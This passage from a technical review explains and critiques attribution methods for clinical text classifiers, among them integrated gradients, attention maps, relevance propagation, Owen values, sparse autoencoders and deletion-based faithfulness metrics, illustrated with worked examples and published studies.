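All three rows satisfy completeness, so a correct total doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, and for text they use all-zero embeddings. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that the choice works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Another option is a row of mask tokens between the usual start and end markers. A classifier may return a fairly high probability for either baseline, as it did for the masked MRI report. The scores then account only for the difference between that probability and the one for the original text.

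Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line. If the last point is the full text, the scores in the example are $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2m}$ for "chest pain" and $-\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2m}$ for "denies". With one point, this is the same as input-times-gradient (0 and −1). With 20 points, the scores are +0.475 and −0.525, and with 300, their total is within 0.004 of the correct value.

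Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise analysts to compare the sum of the scores with the difference between the model's outputs on the text and on the baseline, and to add steps if the two don't match. Few other attribution methods have such a simple check, but it tests only the arithmetic. Integrated gradients still has the problem of off-manifold inputs, because the points along the line are blends of a word and a blank that don't correspond to any word.

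The method can still expose a shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as they should, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer.

### Why clinical models came with attention maps

Many clinical text models of the late 2010s were recurrent networks, which read a note in order and produce a list of numbers $h_t$ for each position. An attention layer then combines these into a single summary,

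$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

and the model makes its prediction from that summary. The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1, so it is natural to read them as shares of importance. They have no sign, though, and a token with a large weight may be pushing the output down.

Attention was attractive for clinical notes because they are long and mostly irrelevant to any one prediction. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, measured how much it helped on hospital notes that averaged roughly 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding attention to a recurrent network raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for predicting readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year. (Logistic regression on word counts reached 0.70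 and 0.82, so attention mainly brought the network level with a model that people can read directly.)

The models that predicted better also produced attention weights with no extra work, and researchers displayed these weights as explanations. Edin and colleagues list five medical coding papers from 2018 to 2023 that did so without comparing attention with any other method. They found no earlier study in the field that tested whether such explanations were faithful.

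### The dispute over attention

In February 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out (occlusion) scores, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For recurrent networks that detected diabetes or classified anaemia from discharge summaries, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47. It was 0.68 and 0.81 for simpler networks that did not mix information between positions.

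Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words could not both be the reason for that output. Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on hospital notes and found τ between 0.24 and 0.49 for recurrent networks. When they replaced the learned attention with word weights from a logistic regression, AUC for readmission fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

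Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and recorded the effect on predictions. They reached the less sweeping conclusion that higher weights tended to matter more, but that the relationship was noisy. Rankings that combined each weight with its gradient predicted importance better, according to the summary of their work in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

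In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one text at a time does not produce a model that training could have reached. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one. Many sets of weights lead to the same result, which is unsurprising because a review may have 179 tokens and the output is a single number.

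Their experiments started with whether the model needed attention at all. With every weight forced to be equal, F1 on a news task barely moved (0.964 to 0.960), so attention could explain little there. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
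|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights carried information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse for diabetes, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter, but just as good for anaemia, which is closer to what Jain and Wallace claimed.

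Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing. When they trained the same model from eight random seeds, its attention on summaries without diabetes varied considerably. They took this as a sign that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights were less abnormal than they looked. The variation is also a reason for hospitals to be cautious, since retraining a model on the same data could change a note's heat map.

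Later work tried to make attention a more faithful explanation or used other methods instead. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several modifications to attention. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist. Attention maps are still used, however. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, but tests this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction changes.

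### Attention in transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with a single attention layer. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for every text. Attention rollout combines them by averaging the heads in each layer, adding the identity matrix to account for information that skips the layer, and multiplying the resulting matrices from the first layer to the last. Edin and colleagues found that rollout performed poorly on medical coding.

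Using only the last layer is also a problem, because by then the numbers at one position can hold information from anywhere in the text. Edin and colleagues found that attention weights were often high on brackets, asterisks and line breaks, and they suspect that the network stores context at these positions. If so, a high weight on a bracket could accurately record where the last layer found its information without showing which words that information came from.

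### Combining attention with gradients

Hybrid methods keep the attention weights but discount those that have little effect on the output. Grad-SAM multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over all layers and heads. AttInGrad, which Edin and colleagues introduced, uses the final attention layer and input-times-gradient. For label $j$ and token $i$,

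$$\mathrm{AttInGrad}_{ji} = A_{ji}\cdot\left\lVert X_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight, $f_j$ is the output for the label, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The reasoning is that attention and gradients often go wrong on different tokens. Suppose a bracket has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.02, while "pneumonia" has 0.10 and 0.50. Attention alone ranks the bracket first, but the products are 0.006 and 0.050. On a standard coding model, AttInGrad matched the evidence marked by professional coders better than either of its ingredients did.

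The product has drawbacks too. It has no sign, its scores do not add up to the output, and it is zero whenever either factor is zero. In the example with $F = c(1-n)$, "chest pain" would score 0 no matter how much attention it received.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

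$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with relevance 0.6, they receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part assigned to constant terms.

Transformers complicate this because an attention layer multiplies weights by representations, and both depend on the text. A common solution is to treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. This makes the layer linear, but it gives no credit to a word that affects the output only by changing those weights. Suppose $1-n$ in the example is the attention weight on "chest pain", and a weaker negation sets $n$ to 0.5. The output is 0.5, and LRP with fixed weights gives all of it to "chest pain" and nothing to the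 negation that halved it. Integrated gradients gives +0.75 to "chest pain" and −0.25 to the negation.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection. They built two small networks that return the same output for every input and showed that LRP gives their inputs different scores. This is a serious fault in an explanation of what a model computes, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know how one particular network arrives at its result.

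### How the methods compare on text

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested several of these families on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. The scores below reflect how far the output fell when they masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so higher is better.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | News (AG News) |
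|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention from the classification token, with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

BERT makes its prediction from the final representation of a special classification token. Attention from this token performed well above chance even without gradients. Grad-SAM, which pools attention between all tokens, did no better on two of the three datasets. The large improvement came from using gradients and the classification token together. Eggen and colleagues describe this hybrid as a Shapley method, but they also show that the Shapley formula only rescales the scores from the simple product.

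The hybrid beat SHAP on long reviews by this measure, but SHAP did better when the test kept only the top 20% of tokens and masked the rest. The classifier's predictions on the masked reviews agreed with its original ones with an F1 of 0.859 for SHAP, 0.812 for the hybrid and 0.752 for attention alone. None of the texts were medical, and both tests may favour SHAP somewhat because they mask tokens, which is also how SHAP computes its scores.

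Eggen and colleagues did not include integrated gradients. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared it with SHAP and attention rollout on short film reviews and judged it the most stable and intuitive of the three. This is weak evidence, because Kancharla compared the methods by inspecting examples and reported no measured scores.

### With and without the model's weights

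Many hospitals will use a classifier that runs on a vendor's servers and returns only labels and probabilities. They then can't use gradients, attention or relevance propagation, and have to choose between occlusion, LIME and Shapley estimates. If the vendor returns only a label, these methods become crude too, since removing a word has no visible effect unless the label changes. Computing gradients on a similar open model doesn't solve the problem, because the scores would explain that model and not the vendor's.

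When the weights are available, gradient methods have the greatest advantage on long documents. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to explain a single example with LIME or Kernel SHAP. Integrated gradients typically needs at most a few hundred passes, whatever the length of the note. Its summed scores keep their sign and their total can be checked, so it is a reasonable default for developers and auditors. AttInGrad needs only one forward and one backward pass, and suits an interface that points a coder to the relevant lines. Raw attention takes even less computation, but the saving is small once the model has run, and adding gradients generally makes the scores more faithful.

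Removal methods are still useful when an analyst has access to the weights. The analyst can compute gradient scores for the whole note, then delete the few highest-scoring words to see whether the output changes.

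## From single tokens to clinical phrases and concepts

The methods described so far score tokens, but much of what clinicians write makes sense only in phrases. "Small vessel disease" is one finding, and none of its three words identifies it alone. "Denies" reverses the meaning of whatever follows it. In "mother had breast cancer", the diagnosis belongs to someone other than the patient. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and only the surrounding words show which. Tokenisers add another problem when they split a word such as "aspirin" into pieces, because each piece gets its own score and the scores can have opposite signs.

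*Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* (Zamir, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used LIME and SHAP to explain models that classify chest X-ray reports as normal or abnormal. In one report, "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "effusion" (a build-up of fluid) pushed the prediction towards abnormal. The main text describes this report as abnormal, but the figure caption describes it as normal. The scores for those two words can't show which label is correct, because radiologists also use both words in normal reports, in phrases like "no pneumothorax or effusion".

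### Scoring a phrase as one unit

The triage classifier returned 0.12 for "denies chest pain" and 0.10 for an empty note, so the phrase contributes only +0.02. Its parts had Shapley values of −0.35 and +0.37. For a doctor who wants to know whether the phrase raised the model's score for a heart problem, +0.02 is the better answer. But a developer can't tell from +0.02 alone whether the model used the two parts, since a model that ignored both would give the phrase a similar score.

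The simplest way to score a phrase is to add up the scores of its tokens. Here the Shapley values give the right total. The occlusion scores add up to −0.64, but deleting the whole phrase changes the output by only 0.02. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds up token scores only for methods whose scores sum to the model's output, such as integrated gradients and relevance propagation.

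Even Shapley values can give a misleading phrase total once the note contains other words. Suppose it reads "Denies chest pain. Sweating." and the model returns these outputs:

| Other words in the text | Without "sweating" | With "sweating" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| denies | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| chest pain | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| denies chest pain | 0.12 | 0.32 |

When "chest pain" is missing, the model applies "denies" to the sweating and returns 0.10. The patient never denied sweating, but this output still enters the calculation. The Shapley values are −0.34 for "denies", +0.41 for "chest pain" and +0.15 for "sweating", so the values for the phrase "denies chest pain" add up to +0.07.

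The alternative is to keep or mask "denies chest pain" as a whole. "Denies" then never appears next to "sweating" in the model's input, and the scores are +0.02 for the phrase and +0.20 for "sweating". This also takes fewer model runs because there are fewer parts to combine. But someone has to choose the phrases in advance, and the words inside them get no individual scores.

### Sentences instead of tokens

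In an early study, Zafar and colleagues compared explanations based on tokens with explanations based on whole sentences. They trained four transformer models on film reviews, Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts, and explained the predictions with SHAP. In one test, they trained each model twice from different random starting points and compared the top 25% of units (tokens or sentences) in the two explanations. On medical abstracts, the overlap (units in both lists as a share of units in either) was typically 9 to 17 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens, but on Wikipedia articles it was 4 to 25 points lower.

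Zafar and colleagues also explained the same text ten times with the same model. On medical abstracts, sentence-level explanations scored 25 to 65 points higher for stability than token-level ones. Much of the gain may come from the small number of sentence subsets. An abstract with ten sentences has 1,024, and the SHAP settings allowed 2,068 samples, enough to cover them all without random sampling. When they added up token scores to get sentence scores, the results often varied more between runs than the token scores did, so the stability came from masking whole sentences.

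It is less clear that highlighting sentences helps readers. Crowdworkers labelled film reviews correctly 87% of the time with no highlighting, 80% with the top words highlighted and 84% with the top sentences highlighted. When they had to spot promotional writing in Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 61% and 65%. Neither difference between words and sentences was significant at the study's corrected threshold. Zafar and colleagues left medical abstracts out of this experiment because it would have needed medical experts.

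Sentences can also be too large a unit for clinical notes. In "No acute infarct, but mild small vessel disease," the radiologist rules out one finding and reports another, and a single score for the sentence can't separate them.

### Linking phrases to medical concepts

An analyst can also group tokens by meaning. Entity-linking software finds medical terms in a note and matches them to entries in a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" all count as one concept. The analyst then adds up the scores for each concept or masks all its mentions at once. This is most useful for global explanations, where the importance of a disease would otherwise be split among its names.

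Errors in concept linking carry over into the explanation. If the linker maps "MS" to multiple sclerosis in a cardiology note, the report will name a disease that may have played no part in the model's prediction. The linker can also miss words that change how a concept applies to the patient. If it picks out "chest pain" but not "denies", the report will show +0.41 for a symptom that the patient doesn't have. The analyst therefore needs software that also marks negation and records whether a condition belongs to the patient or to a relative.

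### Owen values

Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups, give scores to both a phrase and the words in it. For text, software first builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into pairs, then into larger groups, until the whole text is a single group. It then works down from the top. Whenever a group splits in two, each half's score gives equal weight to two cases, one with the other half fully visible and one with it fully masked.

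Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursive formula. For a token $i$ in group $T$, with the text in $Q$ visible outside the group,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2,\\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{|T|}\bigl[v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)\bigr] & \text{if } T \text{ does not split,}\end{cases}$$

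where $T_1$ is the half that contains token $i$ and $v$ is the model's output. The calculation starts with $T$ as the whole text and $Q$ empty.

Suppose the tree first joins "denies" to "chest pain" and then adds "sweating". The phrase "denies chest pain" raises the output by 0.02 whether "sweating" is masked (0.10 to 0.12) or visible (0.30 to 0.32), so it scores +0.02. Inside the phrase, adding "denies" changes the output by −0.02, −0.68, −0.20 or −0.56, depending on which other words are visible, for an average of −0.365. The average for "chest pain" is +0.385.

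| Method | "denies" | "chest pain" | Whole phrase | "sweating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, added up | −0.34 | +0.41 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| Phrase masked as a whole | none | none | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Owen values | −0.365 | +0.385 | +0.02 | +0.20 |

The word scores always add up to the phrase score. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that each member's Owen value is its Shapley share of the group's Shapley value.

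The scores depend on the tree. If the software had joined "chest pain" to "sweating" first, "denies" would score −0.29 and the combined phrase +0.51, and the tree would contain no group for the negated symptom. A tree of neighbouring tokens reflects word order rather than clinical meaning, so its groups may not match the phrases a doctor would recognise.

Researchers have tried other trees. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) describes earlier methods that either used grammatical trees drawn by people or split the text automatically. Its own method divides long documents into paragraphs, then sentences, then words. *SyntaxShap* (2024) uses a tree of grammatical dependencies, but its scores no longer add up to the model's output.

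The number of model runs required is another limitation. Rashid and colleagues show that a full calculation on a balanced tree of depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ runs, or about 262,000 for a text of 512 tokens (depth 9). SHAP's Partition Explainer, the usual software for this, therefore caps the number of runs. It keeps splitting the group with the highest total score, and when it reaches the cap, the tokens in any unsplit group share its score equally. A phrase like "denies chest pain", whose parts cancel out, would be among the last to split. In a long note, both parts could end up with +0.01, and the reader would not see that the model had processed a negation.

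### Speech-language delay at Duke

In *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) used Owen values on real clinical notes at Duke University's health system. They wanted to find visits where a doctor had written down a concern about a child's speech without entering a diagnosis code. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text, on 1,733 pairs of routine check-ups. Each pair included one child who had received a code for speech-language delay and one who never had, matched on age, sex, race or ethnicity, and type of insurance.

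The model processed each note in overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and based its result on the highest-scoring chunk. Its AUC was 0.98 on pairs held back from training and 0.99 for predicting which of 7,016 check-ups from 2023 had a code.

To explain the model, Shu and colleagues took phrases from the groups in the Partition Explainer's tree and ranked them by their average Owen value. "Expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech" ranked highest, and all top 20 phrases had positive scores. They concluded that the model's decisions were "grounded in clinically relevant reasoning".

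The phrases nearly restate the label, so they don't support such a strong conclusion. The notes include the doctor's assessment and plan, where a diagnosis usually appears by name. A model could do very well by finding that name, and a plain search for "speech delay" might do almost as well. The article doesn't report a comparison with such a search. Phrases like "says only five words" or "does not combine words" would be better evidence that the model uses the signs of a delay. The three top phrases also overlap, so the list may count some passages more than once.

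The list is evidence that the model doesn't rely on some crude shortcuts, such as a clinic's name. But, like any pooled list, it can't show whether the model correctly handles "no concern for speech delay" or "brother had speech delay".

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their study may be circular, because they used diagnosis codes as labels for a model meant to find what the codes miss. Their best answer comes from later diagnoses and doesn't depend on the phrases. The model gave 725 of the 2023 visits a probability above 0.90, and 345 of these had no code. Of those 345 children, 136 (39%) later received a diagnosis, which suggests that many of the notes did record a real concern.

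A model that detects written mentions of speech delay is good enough for the study's purpose. The same phrases don't show that the model could recognise a delay before a doctor had named it. Researchers could test that by deleting every explicit mention of the diagnosis from the notes and measuring the AUC again.

### Care-need assessments in Germany

Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, reduced this problem by excluding notes about the outcome from the model's input. They used 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits in Berlin and Brandenburg. Assessors had rated each applicant's independence in six areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and combined the ratings into an overall level of care need. The aim was to learn which circumstances affect these ratings, not to automate them.

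A German clinical version of BERT predicted the six ratings and the overall level, each simplified to three grades. Its average F1 was 80.8, compared with 76.1 for a linear model that used counts of words and short phrases. The linear model is a serious alternative for this task because it is easier to read and the gap is small.

Şerbetci and colleagues added up the scores of word pieces to get word scores, then averaged the word scores over phrases of one to three words. Averaging keeps long phrases from ranking higher just because they contain more words, but it also means a single high-scoring word can outrank the phrase that gives it its meaning. They also discarded negative scores as ambiguous, which in the triage note would keep "chest pain" and drop "denies".

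They then combined the scores from individual applications into a list of phrases for each rating. A simple average favoured phrases that occurred only once in the whole collection, such as "more complex topic content". Their alternative multiplies a phrase's total score by a weight that is higher when the phrase matters for only a few of the ratings:

$$I_{tj}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)\sum_i W^{+}_{ijt}.$$

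Here $W^{+}_{ijt}$ is the positive score of phrase $j$ for rating $t$ in application $i$. $H_j$ is the phrase's entropy, which is low when its importance falls mostly on one rating and high when it is spread evenly over all of them. With this weighting, the top phrases for cognitive skills included "short-term memory patchy", which occurred thousands of times.

One of the study's authors judged the top 20 phrases for each rating. With the weighting, 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients and 86% of those from relevance propagation were relevant and belonged to the right rating. The best linear variant reached 75%. One author's judgments are weak evidence for small differences, but the transformer's lead over the linear model is fairly large.

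Şerbetci and colleagues also tested the weighted list from integrated gradients on the model itself. Removing words from 500 applications in the list's order had a similar effect to removing them in random order, so the list that the rater found most convincing was a poor guide to which words affected the model's output. One possible reason is that a global list ranks words in the same order for every applicant. Anyone using such lists to revise assessment criteria should treat them as suggestions to check against the original applications.

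### Sparse autoencoders

The units so far have all been stretches of text or sets of matching terms. But a network may represent a concept, such as "the patient can no longer live alone", in much the same way however the assessor words it. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such concepts in the network's internal state.

In the list of numbers that a layer holds for a token, each number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret it directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list $x$ as a much longer list of features $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

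$$a=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=Wa+b.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something specific. People name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

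In principle, examining a model's features could reveal what word scores don't show. If a triage model had a feature that was active only for symptoms the patient denies, a developer could see that the model had detected the negation.

A feature can be easy to describe and still have no clinical meaning. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trained autoencoders on medical text, found features for taste sensations and for the specificity of diagnostic tests, and their descriptions had F1 scores of 0.94. A general-purpose autoencoder had a feature whose description scored higher, at 0.99, but that feature responded to the word "get" and its variants.

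Features can also be too narrow. *Glyph* (2026), which applies autoencoders to clinical data, explains that standard autoencoders tend to produce fine-grained features and miss broader concepts, a problem known as feature splitting. An autoencoder might have separate features for several kinds of pneumonia but none for lung infection. *Glyph* trains the first part of the feature list to rebuild the input on its own, which encourages those features to cover broad concepts.

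There is some evidence that features carry over to new medical texts. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders for medical search on one collection and found that the features remained interpretable on others. Developers of classifiers also need to know how a feature relates to the labels. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that plots each feature's activation against the model's predicted probabilities and helps users explore the model's errors. Users can quickly check a feature's name by typing in text to see whether it activates the feature. However, a relationship with the predictions doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature. To test this, a developer has to change the feature's value inside the model and see whether the output changes.

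### An Alzheimer's study with an AI judge

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, combined a sparse autoencoder with attribution methods. They first score the features, then pass the scores back to the input using gradients. If $\psi_i$ is the importance of feature $a_i$, the score for input value $k$ is

$$\Phi_k=\sum_i \psi_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_{\text{input},k}}.$$

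Mamalakis and colleagues studied Alzheimer's disease using text generated from database rows, with sentences like "The patient's sex is: male". This text had little of the negation, abbreviation and loose phrasing that make predictions on real notes hard to explain. In the main dataset, the group labelled "AD" had mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes Alzheimer's but is a different diagnosis. The classifier distinguished this group from healthy controls with 72% accuracy. Without further training, its accuracy on a second dataset, from Latin America, was only 55%.

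Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a second network to merge the scores of six attribution methods into one explanation. Their main result is that adding the autoencoder to this network made its explanations more stable. They measured stability by comparing the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input, taking the worst case among slightly altered inputs. Lower values mean more stable explanations. With the autoencoder, the measure fell from 5.05 to 1.62 for impaired patients and from 5.07 to 1.00 for controls. The autoencoder made almost no difference for ordinary gradient methods.

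These figures are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the merging network's training objective included the stability measures. An explanation can also be stable and still be wrong, since one that was identical for every patient would get a perfect score of 0. On the Latin American data, where the classifier did little better than guessing, the measure was even lower, at 0.68 and 0.47.

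Mamalakis and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.1, rather than a clinician, to judge whether the explanations made sense. They gave it a file for each patient group, with the highlights from three versions of their method, and asked which file showed the disease. It chose correctly for all three versions when there were two groups, but only for the versions with an autoencoder when there were three. It also described the highlights from those versions as more clinically meaningful.

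But each file also contained the patients' full text, so ChatGPT could have identified the sick group without using the highlights. A stricter test would have given it only the highlighted words, with randomly chosen words for comparison.

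## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Highlighted phrases may not show what the classifier used, even if they look sensible to a doctor and stay the same from one run to the next. Analysts rarely have a known correct explanation for comparison, so they test what should happen if the explanation is right. Masking a word it marks as important should change the model's output, and replacing the model's weights with random numbers should change the attribution scores.

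### Deletion tests

Suppose a classifier reads the three-word note "Consolidation, crackles, cough" and returns a probability of 0.90 for pneumonia. (Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid.) An attribution method ranks the words in that order. The analyst masks "consolidation", and the probability falls to 0.60. Masking "crackles" as well lowers it to 0.45, and masking all three words lowers it to 0.42. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

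$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\bigr],$$

where $P(x)$ is the output for the full text, $x^{(i)}$ is the text with the $i$ highest-ranked tokens masked, and $K$ is the number of steps. The drops are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.48, so the AOPC is 0.41.

Another method ranks the same words in the opposite order. Masking "cough" lowers the probability to 0.88, masking "crackles" too lowers it to 0.80, and masking all three gives 0.42, as before. The drops are now 0.02, 0.10 and 0.48, and the AOPC is 0.20. Both methods end with the same masked text, so the difference in AOPC comes entirely from how early each method ranked the important word.

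Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues codified in 2020, are the two most common deletion tests. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=P(x)-P(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(x)-P(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the analyst removes the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens remain, so lower is better. Researchers usually average each over several sizes of $r$, which makes comprehensiveness the AOPC for masking the most important tokens first and sufficiency the AOPC for masking the least important first. The first ranking of the pneumonia note has a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.20.

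Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. In the earlier note, the model returns 0.10 without "chest pain" and "angina", 0.90 with either one and 0.92 with both. An explanation that highlights only "angina" has a sufficiency of 0.02, which is very good, because that word alone almost restores the output. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.02, which is very poor, because "chest pain" remains when "angina" is removed.

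Published figures often come from slightly different formulas. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, count the unmasked text as an extra step, which would change the 0.41 above to 0.31. Other researchers stop after masking half the text.

### What counts as a high score

Masking random words also lowers a model's output, so a deletion score means little without a random ranking for comparison. Zhou and Shah included one when they tested a RoBERTa classifier on film reviews:

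| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search for the best ranking | 0.740 | 0.020 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.22 would be no better than chance for this model but could be close to the maximum for another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) calculated the highest possible AOPC for several classifiers on the same short restaurant and business reviews. It was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another.

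They use two linear models to show why the limits differ. Each model computes a weighted sum of four features and returns 1.0 when all are present. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Because the true contributions are known, the explanation can be perfect, but even then comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher because it relies on fewer features, so its output falls sooner as features are removed.

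Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking achieves on that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{high}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}.$$

If the limits for the pneumonia note were 0.20 and 0.41, a ranking that scored 0.35 would have a rescaled score of 0.71. Finding the limits for a 512-token text took about ten minutes with an approximate search. Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed how methods ranked on a single model. A hospital can therefore use AOPC without rescaling to choose an attribution method for its classifier, but not to argue that one classifier is more explainable than another.

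### The circularity problem

Deletion tests, like occlusion, LIME and SHAP, use the model's outputs for texts with words missing. Most of these texts are unlike the data the model was trained on, so an explanation may score well only because the method and the test both rely on the model's odd outputs for them.

In some cases the result is certain in advance. One test measures how well the scores match the drop in the model's output from masking each word alone. Occlusion scores are those drops, so Zhou and Shah could prove that occlusion always scores best on it. They also asked why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use LIME or SHAP, when a computer can search for the ranking that scores best. Their search built rankings one token at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It beat every standard method, as the table shows.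 Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the resulting rankings exploit quirks of the model, and the rankings also did well on tests with known answers.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply to the usual objection that a drop in the model's score might come from the text being unusual and not from the missing word. They argue that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the analyst replaced the words and the prediction changed. A model trained on masked texts might have predicted something different, but it would be a different model.

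They then argue, more convincingly, that masking words can make an explanation depend partly on the model's random initial weights. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative and explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. Because that input never appeared in training, the output comes largely from the initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

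Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Train on masked text.** Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most of its tokens hidden at random. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked contexts in training.
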